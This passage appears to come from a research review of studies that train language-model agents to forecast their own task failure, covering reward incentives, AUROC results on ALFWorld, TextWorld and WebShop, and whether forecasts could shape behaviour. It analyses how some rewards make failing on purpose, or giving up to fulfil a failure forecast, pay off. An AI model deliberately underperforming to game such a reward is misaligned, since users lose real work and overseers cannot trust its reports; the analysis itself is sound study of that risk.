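Failing on purpose earns exactly 1, so the agent does better by trying. If accurate forecasts counted twice as much, however, an agent with a 20% chance of success would expect 0.2 + 2 × 0.84 = 1.88 by trying and 2 by failing on purpose. The study reports that training didn't reduce success on the tasks, which fits the calculation for equal weights.

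One version of the training adds a smaller term to the reward, 0.4*c*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the forecast, to keep forecasts from collapsing to 0 or 1. Because this term is largest at a forecast of 0.5, it shifts the forecast that earns the highest expected reward from the true chance of success, *p*, to (*p* + 0.2)/1.4. An agent with a 10% chance of success does best by reporting about 21%, so this version doesn't reward exactly honest forecasts.

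In a first set of experiments, the agent trained on recorded runs and never acted on its own outputs, so its forecasts couldn't have changed the outcomes and conformity can't explain its scores. Its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), from 0.58 to 0.72 on TextWorld (text adventure games) and from 0.46 to 0.85 on WebShop (online shopping). But a simple predictor that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the agent's output reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, so the trained agent beat it only on WebShop. Some signal remained after the researcher removed the effects of step count and output length, with AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81.

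Using a strictly proper reward for forecasts made little difference to AUROC in these runs. On WebShop, rewarding forecasts with the Brier score gave an AUROC of 0.86, and an improper rule based on absolute error gave a statistically indistinguishable 0.84. This doesn't show that the improper rule produced honest probabilities, since AUROC depends only on how they are ranked.

When the agent trained by acting in ALFWorld, four versions of the reward raised the AUROC of its early forecasts by 0.05 to 0.10. A control agent rewarded only for succeeding and for stating its confidence in the right format improved by 0.02, which could have been chance. The average gap between stated confidence and success rates fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

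Comparing forecasts across tasks can reward an agent for recognising which tasks are hard, so the study also compares successful and failed attempts at the *same* task. The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell which of several attempts at one task would succeed. An outsider who knew the agent's record on similar tasks might have made the same forecasts.

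### Could the forecast have changed the behaviour?

The table shows which results leave room for the forecast, or a reward for making it accurate, to affect what the model did.

| Study | Could the acting run see the forecast? | Did training reward accurate forecasts? |
|---|---|---|
| Gondil | No | No |
| *Looking Inward* | No | Yes |
| Naphade and colleagues | No | No |
| Blandfort and Pawar, main tests | No | No |
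| Blandfort and Pawar, fine-tuning | No | Yes |
| Raghu and colleagues | Possibly, at later steps | No |
| *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, recorded runs | No, the runs were already over | Yes |
| *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, live runs | Possibly, at later steps | Yes |

Only the agents that forecast while they work could have acted to match their own forecasts within a run. Gemma's raw forecasts scored poorly, so it probably wasn't reliably fulfilling its own predictions. An agent could make a forecast of failure come true by giving up, but it can't make itself succeed just by forecasting success.

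Running the same agent with and without a forecast request would directly test whether the request changes its behaviour. Raghu and colleagues asked for a confidence at every step of every run, and the control agent in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* also had to state one, so neither comparison shows how the agent would have behaved if it hadn't been asked. Blandfort and Pawar say their method assumes that asking a model about its behaviour doesn't influence that behaviour. They note that survey researchers call such an influence the *mere-measurement effect*.

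A developer could fairly easily check whether a coding agent's forecast that it will run the tests affects whether it does, because she can restart the agent many times from just before the forecast. She would ask for no forecast in some runs, ask for one but hide it from the agent afterwards in others, and leave it visible in the rest. If the agent ran the tests equally often in all three groups, she could rule out a large effect of the forecast on its behaviour. If it ran them more often only when it could see a high forecast, she should score the forecast against the runs where it was hidden.
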